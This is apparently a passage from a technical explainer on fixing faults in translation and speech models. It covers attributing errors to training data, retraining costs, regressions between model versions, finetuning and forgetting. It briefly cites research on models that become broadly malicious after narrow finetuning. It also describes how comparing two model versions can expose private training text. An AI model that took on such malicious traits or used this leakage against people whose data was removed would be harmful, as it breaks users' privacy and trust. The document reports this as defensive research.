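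The researchers first tested the method on planted errors. In a set of news summaries, they replaced some names with others, such as "England" with "China", and gave the method five faulty outputs for each swap. The method averaged 93 out of 100 on a measure of how well a ranking puts the planted errors first. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, averaged 13, and TracIn averaged 3. In a test on one of the swaps, leaving out the comparison with corrected outputs cut the method's score from 96 to 18, while adding both the comparison and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87. The human corrections therefore matter more than exactly how influence is computed.

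The main experiment tried to remove a fault that the researchers had not planted. BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder, had learned from *New York Times* data to name people in summaries who did not appear in the article. The training summaries often name the reviewer ("Peter Marks reviews David Marshall Grant play Snakebit"), but the article text does not. BART therefore generated reviewers' names without any basis in the article, and credited this review to Ben Brantley. The researchers took 20 summaries with invented people, removed the names by hand, scored the training data, removed examples based on the scores, and finetuned a fresh copy of BART on the rest.

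| Method of choosing examples | Examples removed | Summaries with an invented person | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| Name-checking program | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |

Removing 20,000 examples reduced hallucinations by 34%, and removing 50,000 reduced them by 71%. After the larger removal, the model began its summary of the Snakebit article with "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play Snakebit" and named no reviewer.

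The name-checking program found an invented person in about 18% of the training summaries. If those were the 23,000 it removed, the full set held roughly 130,000, and Contrastive Error Attribution removed more than a third of them. The program found no fault in over half of the summaries that method removed. Some of these did contain errors, which the program missed because it didn't recognise names such as Joanne Starkey. But the method probably removed many good examples too, because ROUGE-L fell by two points, whereas the program's more selective removal raised it slightly. A rule is the better choice when a developer can write one for the fault, but Contrastive Error Attribution needs only 20 corrected outputs, so it is most useful when nobody can.

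The method also worked on a dataset of restaurant descriptions written from structured data, where correcting five outputs cut the rate of semantic errors from 6.08% to 2.76%. Rules that other researchers wrote by hand after analysing hundreds of samples cut it to 1.43%. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the errors come from noisy data, and that it may help less when the dataset is clean or the model has learned a false pattern from correct examples.

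Retraining in this study meant finetuning the same pretrained BART again on corrected data, which takes less compute than training from scratch. The cleaning covered only the finetuning data, so a fault from pretraining would have survived. Many translation models now start from a language model that someone else pretrained, and for their developers this partial retraining is the practical option.

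### Attribution since 2025

Recent work on attribution mostly uses decoder-only language models, so applying it to translators or speech recognisers involves some guesswork. Still, this work supports the premise that removing the right examples changes behaviour. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that every method it tried for replacing documents relevant to a fact lowered the model's average accuracy on such facts. *Concept Influence* (2026) studied models that become broadly malicious after finetuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, and found that removing the examples its methods flagged measurably changed this trait. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a procedure similar to that of Ladhak and colleagues, training the model both towards and away from a generated text. Removing the examples it identified and retraining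 made the text less likely, and using both directions worked better than using one.

Methods for finding the training examples that cause a behaviour are still unreliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or state a particular fact. After confirming that the knowledge came from those sentences, they checked whether influence functions identified them. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but often did not contain the pattern or fact. A developer who deleted them would lose related, useful data and might leave the cause in place.

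An error in a single training pair is much easier to trace than one that hundreds of pairs support. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. With one document per fact, a leading method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing.

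Yu and colleagues identified part of the cause. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. When the model has strongly memorised an error, p may be 0.99 for a token, so the factor is 0.01 and the token adds almost nothing to the score. Using a loss without that factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

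Word search remains a strong competitor to attribution. BM25 did well throughout these tests because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents. When *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted the facts so that the wording no longer matched, attribution consistently beat word search. A developer investigating "yards" might as well start by searching the corpus for it, but the examples that taught the model to invent reviewers may not contain the name of the reviewer it invented.

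Estimates can also be wrong because they assume the wrong training method. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), TracIn and related methods assume plain gradient descent, but most developers train with the more elaborate AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 in one test with GPT-2. With a larger model, Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation with this correction ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the size of the training steps.

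Whatever the method, developers must retrain the model to check that the fault is gone, and one run may not be enough. Models trained on the same data with different random starting weights behave differently, so a fault may disappear by chance. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained 12 models for each filtering experiment, combining four sets of starting weights with three orderings of the data. That is feasible for a small finetuned model, but few developers could repeat the full training of a large translator 12 times.

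### The cost in compute

At equal model and batch size, every training update takes the same amount of compute, so the total grows in proportion to the number of updates. Against the 300,000 updates that Raunak and Menezes used for their translator, finetuning it for 1,000 would cost

$$\frac{1{,}000}{300{,}000} = \frac{1}{300} \approx 0.33\%$$

of the original run. In a larger study at Google, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained encoder-decoders with up to about three billion weights for 500,000 updates each, which makes the ratio 1/500.

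*No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that training NLLB-200, Meta's encoder-decoder for 200 languages, took 51,968 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s and emitted 8.39 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At the chips' rated 400 watts, that is about 20,800 kilowatt-hours. A cluster of 512 such chips would need just over four days if it ran without interruption. The project's evaluations took another 51,200 chip-hours. By comparison, *adaptMLLM* (2024) reports finetuning a multilingual model for English–Irish translation on 13,000 lines of text in 3.5 hours, using 1.1 kilowatt-hours. Training NLLB-200 took about 15,000 times as many chip-hours, though some of that may come from a difference in model size.

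These ratios apply to retraining from scratch. Ladhak and colleagues instead started again from a pretrained model, which takes about as much compute as any other finetuning. All their experiments together took roughly 200 hours on a machine with four A100s. Retraining takes much more compute when the fault is in the pretraining data.

### Waiting for the next version

A developer can collect requests and handle them all in one scheduled retraining. If retraining takes 300,000 updates and each request would otherwise need its own finetune of 1,000 updates, the two approaches take the same number of updates at 300 requests. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because a developer can also combine requests in one finetune.

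Batching corrections makes users wait longer for fixes. Suppose a company retrains every 90 days, and training and testing take 18 days. If complaints arrive evenly through the cycle, users wait an average of 45 days for the next run to start, so they wait 63 days for a fix on average and 108 at most. That may be tolerable for a clumsy phrase in a product manual, but an error that turns six feet into six metres in safety advice needs a stopgap, such as a lookup table.

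The developer learns only after retraining whether the removed examples caused the fault. If they didn't, the user has to wait for another training cycle. Testing the removal on a smaller model first would give an earlier answer, provided the smaller model has the same fault. Batching corrections also makes diagnosis harder. If a new model includes 300 corrections and some output gets worse, any of them could be responsible, or none, since retraining also changes outputs that the corrections didn't target.

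## What else changes when a model is retrained

A developer who retrains a translation model to stop it converting yards to metres will find that it also translates many unrelated sentences differently. If the correction is small, most of these changes would have appeared even if the developer had retrained the model on the original data.

This happens because training is partly random. The weights start at random values, the program shuffles the examples, and most developers use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each update so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. A different random seed, the number that fixes all these choices, leads to different final weights. Two runs usually have about the same average error but make errors on different inputs. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers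 that differed only in their starting weights. Each labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

Small differences between models have more chances to change the output of a translator than of an image classifier, because a translator outputs a token at every step instead of a single label. If two translators agree on each token 95% of the time, independently of the other tokens, they produce the same 20-token sentence only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. In practice, one changed token can also change the ones after it.

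### Two translators from the same data

Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much translations change when a model is retrained. Working at Amazon, they trained encoder-decoders to translate between English and German, Russian and Japanese, in both directions. For each direction they trained the model twice on the same data (between 8.6 million and 143 million sentence pairs), changing only the random seed. They then measured the share of translations of a news test set that were identical between the two models. They also measured what they call stability, a BLEU score that treats one model's output as the reference for the other's, so 100 means that nothing changed.

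About 80% of translations changed, according to the paper's introduction, but its detailed results imply an average of about 88%, ranging from 70% for German to English to 98% for English to Japanese. Doubling the training data made little difference.

The researchers then tried adding a "teacher" model's translations to the training data. They trained the teacher first, used it to translate the source sentences, and then trained the new model on equal amounts of original and teacher-translated text.

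| Direction | Identical outputs, ordinary training | Identical outputs, with teacher's translations | Stability, ordinary training | Stability, with teacher's translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 14.2% | 27.9% | 72.5 | 82.0 |
| German to English | 30.4% | 46.3% | 78.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Russian | 7.4% | 14.3% | 60.5 | 72.9 |
| Russian to English | 11.3% | 24.8% | 67.0 | 77.1 |
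| English to Japanese | 2.1% | 5.6% | 53.6 | 65.1 |
| Japanese to English | 3.6% | 8.4% | 40.8 | 56.9 |

The share of identical outputs roughly doubled, though on average nearly four in five translations still changed. Most of the benefit remained when the two models learned from different teachers, and a weaker teacher improved stability almost as much as a stronger one. BLEU also rose by about a point. Hsu and colleagues think the method works because it makes the data more uniform. A model translates the same phrase in fewer ways than human translators do, so chance has less effect on the result.

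This remedy can undo a deletion. If the teacher translates "yards" as "Meter", its output puts the fault back into the corrected data, as backtranslation can. The developer needs a teacher without the fault, or a detector to remove the teacher's bad translations.

### Counting what got worse

A changed translation need not be worse. The changes that users complain about are negative flips, inputs that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. With f₀ as the old model and f₁ as the new one, the negative flip rate over N test inputs is

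$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_0(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f_1(x_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

where the bold 1 counts one for each input that meets the condition. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, also divide this rate by the new model's error rate. The result, which they call negative flip impact, is the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make.

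Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and the new one gets 920.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 30 negative flips give a negative flip rate of 3%. They also make up 37.5% of the new model's 80 errors, and were avoidable in the sense that the old model got those inputs right. The two-point rise in accuracy is the net result of 50 gains and 30 losses, so neither figure can be recovered from it alone.

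In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) finetuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on seven text classification tasks. Repeating the finetuning with a new random seed produced negative flips on 4.3% of inputs on average, meaning that the old model classified them correctly and the new one did not. Moving to a larger BERT raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points but produced negative flips on 4.6% of inputs.

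The flips clustered by linguistic pattern. Xie and colleagues also ran behavioural tests, each with 500 cases of one pattern, and found that models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test. The old model made no errors when a sentence pair differed only by a synonym, but its larger replacements failed 77% of those cases on average over five seeds. An update can therefore break a behaviour even when it raises the benchmark score.

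Cai and colleagues found similar rates for structured outputs. In one of their tasks, a sequence-to-sequence model turned requests to a virtual assistant into nested descriptions of what the user wanted. Training on all of the data instead of four-fifths of it raised the share of fully correct outputs by less than a percentage point. Negative flips affected 3.0% of requests and made up 21% of the new model's errors. The new model trained on all the old examples too, so this is not catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities during finetuning on new data.

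Each request in that task has one correct answer, but a sentence has many correct translations, so an exact comparison with a reference would count good translations as errors. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, propose scoring each output with a measure such as BLEU and counting the inputs on which the score falls. They also report the average size of the fall, because the count treats small and large drops alike. But Hsu and colleagues consider automatic scores too unreliable for single sentences.

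Two professional annotators instead scored translations from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.2, and a negative flip was counted when both gave the new translation a lower score than the old one. With ordinary retraining, the rate was 18.0% into German, 16.1% into Russian and 14.9% into Japanese. These figures probably overstate the harm, because a drop of 0.2 from each annotator was enough to count as a flip. Also, if both annotators had judged each changed German translation better or worse at random, they would have agreed that 21% of all the translations were worse. Adding the teacher's translations cut the rate to 7.4% for German and 10.2% for Russian but left Japanese at 15.0%.

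Flips are easier to count for a single behaviour. The same researchers used English sentences whose context reveals the gender of someone in a named profession, and checked the gender in each translation with a program. For German, a new seed produced negative flips on 5.2% of sentences, and these flips made up 17% of the new model's errors. A developer could likewise use the unit detector that found the "yards" error to count sentences in which the old model kept the unit and the new one changed it.

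Developers of older translation systems had the same problem. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) describes a rule-based program in which improving the translation of one construction often made another worse, because many interpretations of a sentence competed. Its developers expected this and ran each new version on a fixed set of about 10,000 sentences. To find out whether removing 500 bad unit pairs harmed other translations, the developer of a neural translator also has to retrain on the uncorrected data and compare the results, because a new seed alone makes many translations worse.

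Other losses come from the balance of the data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model that was first finetuned in several rounds, then retrained from the base model in a single round on all the finetuning data. The new version was better at conversation, but its score for English-to-Tamil translation fell from 54.3 to 47.6 on chrF, which counts matching runs of characters. Translation made up only 1.4% of the text it learned to produce. The paper lists this as one of several possible causes but does not test them separately.

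### Keeping the new model close to the old one

One way to reduce negative flips is distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old one as well as the training data. The loss gains a term that measures how far the two models' outputs differ:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda \sum_i w_i \, D\big(f_1(x_i), f_0(x_i)\big)$$

D is the distance between the outputs, and λ sets how much it matters. Ordinary distillation gives every example the same weight w_i, so the new model also imitates the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues give more weight to examples that the old model got right. On images, this cut the negative flip rate between two runs from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged.

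Ensembles reduce flips without using the old model. Several new models, trained with different seeds, vote on the output or average their probabilities, which cancels many of the errors specific to one training run. Xie and colleagues found that an ensemble of five cut the negative flip rate by 56% when the old and new models had the same design, compared with 31% for distillation. When the new models were larger than the old one, the ensemble cut the rate by 21% and distillation by 36%. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute per input as a single model.

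Distillation has reduced flips less reliably in tasks with longer outputs. Cai and colleagues replaced the correct training answers with the old model's outputs, which hardly reduced flips in a grammar-parsing task. They suspect that the old model's outputs on its own training sentences were nearly all correct, so the data barely changed. When Hsu and colleagues trained the new translator on the old one's translations, human-judged flips fell from 18.0% to 14.4% for German but rose from 14.9% to 19.1% for Japanese.

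Cai and colleagues had more success with re-ranking. The new model generates ten candidate outputs, and the system returns the one the old model gives the highest probability. For the virtual assistant task, with a larger pretrained model as the update, re-ranking cut the negative flip rate from 3.2% to 0.7% and slightly raised accuracy. However, both models have to stay in memory.

A developer can also average the weights of the two models. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, compute

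$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

where θ stands for all the weights and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the result is the new model, and at α = 1 it is the old one. If a weight is 0.8 in the old model and 0.4 in the new one, α = 0.25 gives 0.5. The developer chooses α after training, by testing several values, and the resulting model is no slower than either original.

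The method works only if the new model starts from the old one's weights and then trains on the old and new data together. When Schumann and colleagues started again from the pretrained model, the new model ended up three times as far from the old one, and averaging the two gave inaccurate models. Developers therefore can't use the method with a model they have retrained from scratch. When training started from the old weights, the researchers report up to three times fewer negative flips than with ordinary retraining, at about the same accuracy. On a set of banking queries, the negative flip rate fell from 3.0% to 0.8%. Averaging did not help when the update added a new category of news article. The researchers tested only text classification and left text generation to later work.

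Most of these methods make it harder to delete a behaviour, because they favour whatever the old model did. If "Meter" is among the ten candidates for a sentence about yards, re-ranking may well select it. With distillation, the developer can exempt the inputs that show the fault. This isn't possible with averaging, so the developer has to check at each value of α whether the fault has come back. Ensembles avoid the problem because they don't use the old model.

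Another option is to limit the damage in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds the behaviour of declining questions that cannot be answered from the image. The method does not change the answering model, and it sets the threshold for declining according to how many correct answers are lost on separate test images. A speech recogniser that has to output nothing for noise needs a similar limit on how much real speech it drops.

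### New versions of language models

A translator built on a language model also changes when its developer moves to a new base model. Echterhoff and colleagues studied such updates at Apple, on tasks including summarisation. The developer starts with a LoRA for the old base model, trains another for the new one, and then trains the new LoRA further using their method. Where the new LoRA predicts the wrong next token in the training data, it learns from the old model's probabilities, and elsewhere it learns from the new model's. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, with the largest reduction in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

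Users of commercial models can't adjust the weights in this way, and often have little time to test. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that four in five open-source applications that replaced a retired language model did so only after it had stopped working.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 test items 50 times each on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to measure what can change from one model to the next. They counted a model as reliably worse on an item only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. Average scores in knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model was reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the items in each area.

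Repeated trials matter because these models can give different answers to the same question. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which a single trial missed 42% of the items that had really changed. A translation model that always picks the most likely token needs only one trial per sentence.

The measured change also depends on the scoring rules. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that allowed differences in surface format. The larger drop is a regression only if the customer's software needs the exact format.

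If a developer could predict negative flips, the system could send risky inputs to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. In one example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal and the new one chose the howler monkey. Low confidence in the new model was the best warning for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, it more often helped to compare the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer. No signal worked for every task and update. (Their flip rates are not directly comparable with the others here, because they divide by the inputs that the old model got right. In the example of 1,000 inputs, that would give 30/900, or 3.3%.)

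An update also makes the corrections a company has already collected less useful. Human translators may have corrected thousands of the old model's outputs, but the new model makes different errors and may even write better sentences than the corrected ones. *StalePO* (2026) calls these corrections stale and trains the updated model to avoid the errors they reveal, without imitating the corrected text. The share of error-free segments rose by 14.9 percentage points for English to Hindi and 4.6 for English to Turkish.

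### What two versions reveal about the data

Retraining can also expose the data that a developer added or removed. Someone with both versions of the model can look for text to which one assigns a much higher probability than the other. Such text was probably in only one of the two training sets.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) tested this with models that predict the next word, in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. They trained one model on a public dataset and another on the same data plus a small amount of text that stood in for private data. They then searched for the phrases whose probability differed most between the two models. The extra text was an invented sentence inserted repeatedly in some tests and real newsgroup messages in others.

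A search using both the original and updated models could recover whole inserted phrases even when these made up only 0.0001% of the training text, provided the words were rare. In a test with messages about Middle Eastern politics, one phrase appeared six times. Given its first word, the search ranked the full phrase second. The same search using only the updated model did not place it in the top 10,000.

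If a company removes a person's messages and retrains its model, anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one and look for text that has become less probable. An erasure request can therefore expose the data that the person wanted removed. Published models are especially vulnerable because the developer can't recall every copy of the old weights.

Adding a large amount of harmless data to the same update did not reliably hide the private text. Inserted sentences leaked more when the researchers finetuned the old model than when they retrained from scratch. With real messages, this difference shrank as they mixed in more public data.

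Several defences helped, though their drawbacks varied. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, stopped the search from finding the inserted phrase. It also cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from about 23% to between 12% and 13%. Training further on public data before releasing the model greatly reduced the leak, as did showing users only the few most likely next words.

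Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues assumed that an attacker could see the probability of every possible next word in both versions. Anyone who downloads two versions of an open speech recogniser or translator has that access, but a customer of a translation service usually sees only the finished text. The researchers did not test translators, so it is uncertain how much two versions of a translator would reveal.

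## Adding a behaviour by finetuning, and what the model forgets

Finetuning a model on examples of a new behaviour takes far less compute than retraining it and tends to change fewer of its existing outputs. The main drawback is forgetting. Training on the new examples can damage abilities that those examples don't require.

### Teaching a translator new instructions

In *On Instruction-Finetuning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Raunak, Grundkiewicz and Junczys-Dowmunt (2024) taught an encoder-decoder 30 behaviours that customers might want from a translator. One was using a specified term, such as "Kräutermedizin" for "herbal medicines" when translating from English to German. Others included formal address, the past tense and leaving out profanity.

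The dataset for each behaviour had about 1,000 examples, either filtered from the original training data or translated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each source sentence came after an instruction such as "informal", which sat between two new marker tokens that separated it from the text to translate. A tenth of the examples were kept for testing.

Next they mixed in ordinary sentence pairs, two for every example of a new behaviour, and trained for three passes over the data. They had adjusted this ratio until general translation stopped getting worse on a validation set. Without the ordinary pairs, general translation got worse.

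The terminology instruction changed 60.4% of the translations it applied to and brought them closer to the desired ones, raising chrF from 76.2 to 80.2. An empty instruction changed only 0.06% of translations. The model's original behaviour, general translation without an instruction, improved slightly, from 61.6 to 61.9. But a better average score doesn't prove the model follows the instruction. In one test of the profanity instruction, chrF rose by 11 points although the model succeeded on only 40% of the sentences. For terminology, a developer should also count how often the required term appears.

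### Learning rate and stopping point

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the number of passes over the new examples sets how many updates the model gets. The model barely learns the behaviour if both are low, but if both are high it fits the examples too closely and loses other abilities. Developers often end training when the score on a separate validation set stops improving, but a small batch of corrections leaves few examples for one.

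Knowles, Larkin and colleagues (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs in Continual Learning for Parliamentary Neural Machine Translation Systems*, avoided this by using older data to choose fixed settings. They finetuned English–French translators on Canadian parliamentary debates in batches of 3,000 sentence pairs, about a day's worth. Using 16 batches from 2020, they tried six learning rates with eight different numbers of passes, and looked for settings that gave a high, steady gain in BLEU on the next batch. For English to French, they chose a learning rate of 0.00001 and eight passes. Several other combinations did about as well, but quality collapsed when the learning rate and the number of passes were both too high.

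In these trials, the finetuned English–French model scored higher on debates from the following two weeks than a model trained from scratch on all the old and new data. This supports the usual practice of finetuning for additions. The new text was about 1% of the total, so retraining gave it little weight, while the finetuned model had just trained on it. Each update changed about a quarter of 4,000 test translations. Using other languages and data, Hsu and colleagues saw 70% to 98% of translations change after retraining.

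### Separate adapters for separate fixes

If a developer finetunes the same model repeatedly, each update builds on the ones before, so withdrawing one fix means redoing every later one. Han, Baby and Mendelev (2023), in *Residual Adapters for Targeted Updates in RNN-Transducer Based Speech Recognition System*, kept the fixes apart by giving each its own adapters. An adapter is a small network placed between the layers of a frozen model. It compresses a layer's output h into a shorter vector, expands that again and adds the result to h. With n fixes active, the next layer receives

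$$h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(h)$$

where A_i is the adapter for fix i. The developer can remove any term from the sum without retraining the others.

The researchers tested this at Amazon on a speech recogniser for voice assistants, trained on 47,700 hours of audio. The recogniser was an RNN-transducer, which has an encoder and a small decoder but, unlike Whisper, ties its text to short slices of audio. They added 20 words that the model had never seen, such as song titles and newly popular foods, using an average of 36.5 recordings per word. They split the words into three groups, trained a separate set of adapters for each, and then switched on all three sets. During training they mixed the new recordings with the original data in different proportions.

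| Share of new recordings in training | New words recognised | Relative rise in word error rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 29.4% | – |
| 1% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 97.6% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 75.3% | 257.5% |

Freezing the original weights therefore doesn't prevent forgetting, because active adapters change the output for every request. Including the original data reduced forgetting, but a firm that has only downloaded a model doesn't have that data. The recognition figures somewhat overstate accuracy, since a word counts as recognised if it appears in any of the model's five best transcripts. The researchers chose this measure because a production system uses another language model to pick among those five.

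In the three-group test, each set of adapters had less than 2% as many weights as the model. A second test combined ten sets, each for two words. The damage to ordinary requests grew roughly with the square of the number of sets, though it stayed below 2% when new recordings made up 1% of the training mix. Adapters are therefore a good way to make a few urgent fixes between larger updates, but hundreds of them could cause serious damage.

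### Why new training damages old abilities

The loss in finetuning is the usual one, summed over the new examples only:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{new}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights. No term in this sum depends on how the model handles an old input, so an update can ruin an old translation without raising the loss. And since the model uses the same weights for old and new inputs, most updates affect both. An update with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L_new, which changes the loss on the old data by approximately

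$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients of (2, −1) on the new data and (−1, 1) on the old. Their dot product is −3, so a finetuning step on the new data with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the old loss by 0.03. If the gradients had pointed in similar directions, the step would have improved the old translations too. Mixing in old examples adds their gradient to the update, which makes the old loss rise less.

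The model is especially likely to forget words that are missing from the new data. At every position, training raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the others, so a word that is never the correct token only loses probability. In *Continual Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained an English–German encoder-decoder on 232,000 sentence pairs about information technology and then on 205,000 from law. Afterwards the model no longer produced computing terms, even when translating computing texts. In its final layer, the weights for the old words had become much smaller than those for the new ones.

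### Elastic weight consolidation

A well-trained model is near a minimum of its old loss, where the old gradient is close to zero, so the first small updates do little harm. As the weights move further, the old loss rises roughly with the square of the distance, and faster for some weights than for others. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds an estimate of this rise to the finetuning loss:

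$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{old},i})^2$$

The current value of weight i is θ_i, and θ_old,i is its value before finetuning. F_i measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old behaviour overall. To estimate F_i, the developer runs old examples through the model and averages the squared gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty if F_i is 4, but only 0.00005 if F_i is 0.01. Training can therefore change a weight with a low F_i almost freely. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for damage that comes from changing several weights together.

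Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019) applied the method to translation in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*. They write the penalty without the ½, which only changes the scale of λ. Their encoder-decoders used LSTMs, a recurrent design that transformers have since replaced. They trained the models on general text, finetuned them on patent abstracts, and measured BLEU on general text again. For each remedy, the table gives the best model that translated patents at least as well as ordinary finetuning.

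| Direction | Before finetuning | Ordinary finetuning | With distillation | With elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| German to English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| English to Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| Russian to English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| English to Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Chinese to English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 28.7 |

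Ordinary finetuning nearly destroyed the model's general translation ability. The penalty restored between 54% and 85% of the lost BLEU. It did better than distillation from the old model in every translation direction, though only barely from Russian to English. Estimating F took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, with 500,000 sentences from the original data. The developer doesn't need those sentences again during finetuning.

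### What a translator forgets

BLEU can fall because translations got worse or merely because the model now prefers different words. To separate the two, Saunders and DeNeefe (2024), in *Domain adapted machine translation*, looked at individual tokens. They finetuned two transformer encoder-decoders, one for German to English and one for English to Japanese, on eight subject domains. They trained for 20,000 updates each time in order to cause forgetting, so a careful developer might see less of it. For each token w, they counted the correct uses that disappeared from the translations of a general test set:

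$$\text{Forget}(w) = \sum_j \max\big(\min(o_j, r_j) - \min(a_j, r_j),\; 0\big)$$

For sentence j, r_j is the number of times w occurs in the human reference, o_j the number in the old model's translation, and a_j the number in the finetuned model's. If "billion" occurs once in the reference and once in the old model's translation, but not in the finetuned model's, the count goes up by one.

Some replacements were correct but unnecessary, such as "match" for "game", though Saunders and DeNeefe point out that these can still confuse users. Others changed the meaning. After finetuning on medical text, the model sometimes wrote "million" for "billion", and after finetuning on the Koran it wrote "month" for "week". Both finetuning datasets contained the replacement but not the original word. Before finetuning on the Koran, the model wrote "England" 14 times in the general test set. Afterwards,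 it changed ten of these to "United Kingdom" and left out the other four. It also replaced "Internet" with "web", although the Koran data used "web" only for a spider's web. The target words in the new data can therefore cause these errors even when nothing in the source sentence resembles that data.

Saunders and DeNeefe then looked for properties of the data that would predict forgetting. Across the eight domains, the loss of BLEU and COMET was significantly related to the share of the model's target-language vocabulary that appeared in the new data, but not to the number of sentence pairs. The rank correlation with vocabulary share was 0.7 for BLEU and 0.9 for COMET (1 would be a perfect match in order). To test whether vocabulary share was the cause, they added general sentence pairs only if the translation contained a token not yet in the finetuning set, and compared this with adding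 as many random general pairs as there were pairs in the new data.

| New domain | New pairs | Vocabulary covered | BLEU lost on general text, no old data added | Random old pairs added | Pairs added for missing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 223,000 | 52% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Koran | 18,000 | 23% | 22.3 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Law | 467,000 | 59% | 4.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Medicine | 248,000 | 48% | 8.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
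| Subtitles | 500,000 | 62% | 5.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| TED talks (Japanese) | 220,000 | 62% | 4.8 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Kyoto articles (Japanese) | 427,000 | 72% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Business dialogue (Japanese) | 20,000 | 29% | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

For software, choosing old pairs by vocabulary prevented most of the damage with about 19,000 pairs instead of 223,000. The smaller set also interfered less with the new task. BLEU on software text rose by 7.9 points, compared with 6.5 with the larger random set and 8.2 with no old data. Choosing by vocabulary helped much less for TED talks and subtitles, which already covered nearly all the tokens in the general test set.

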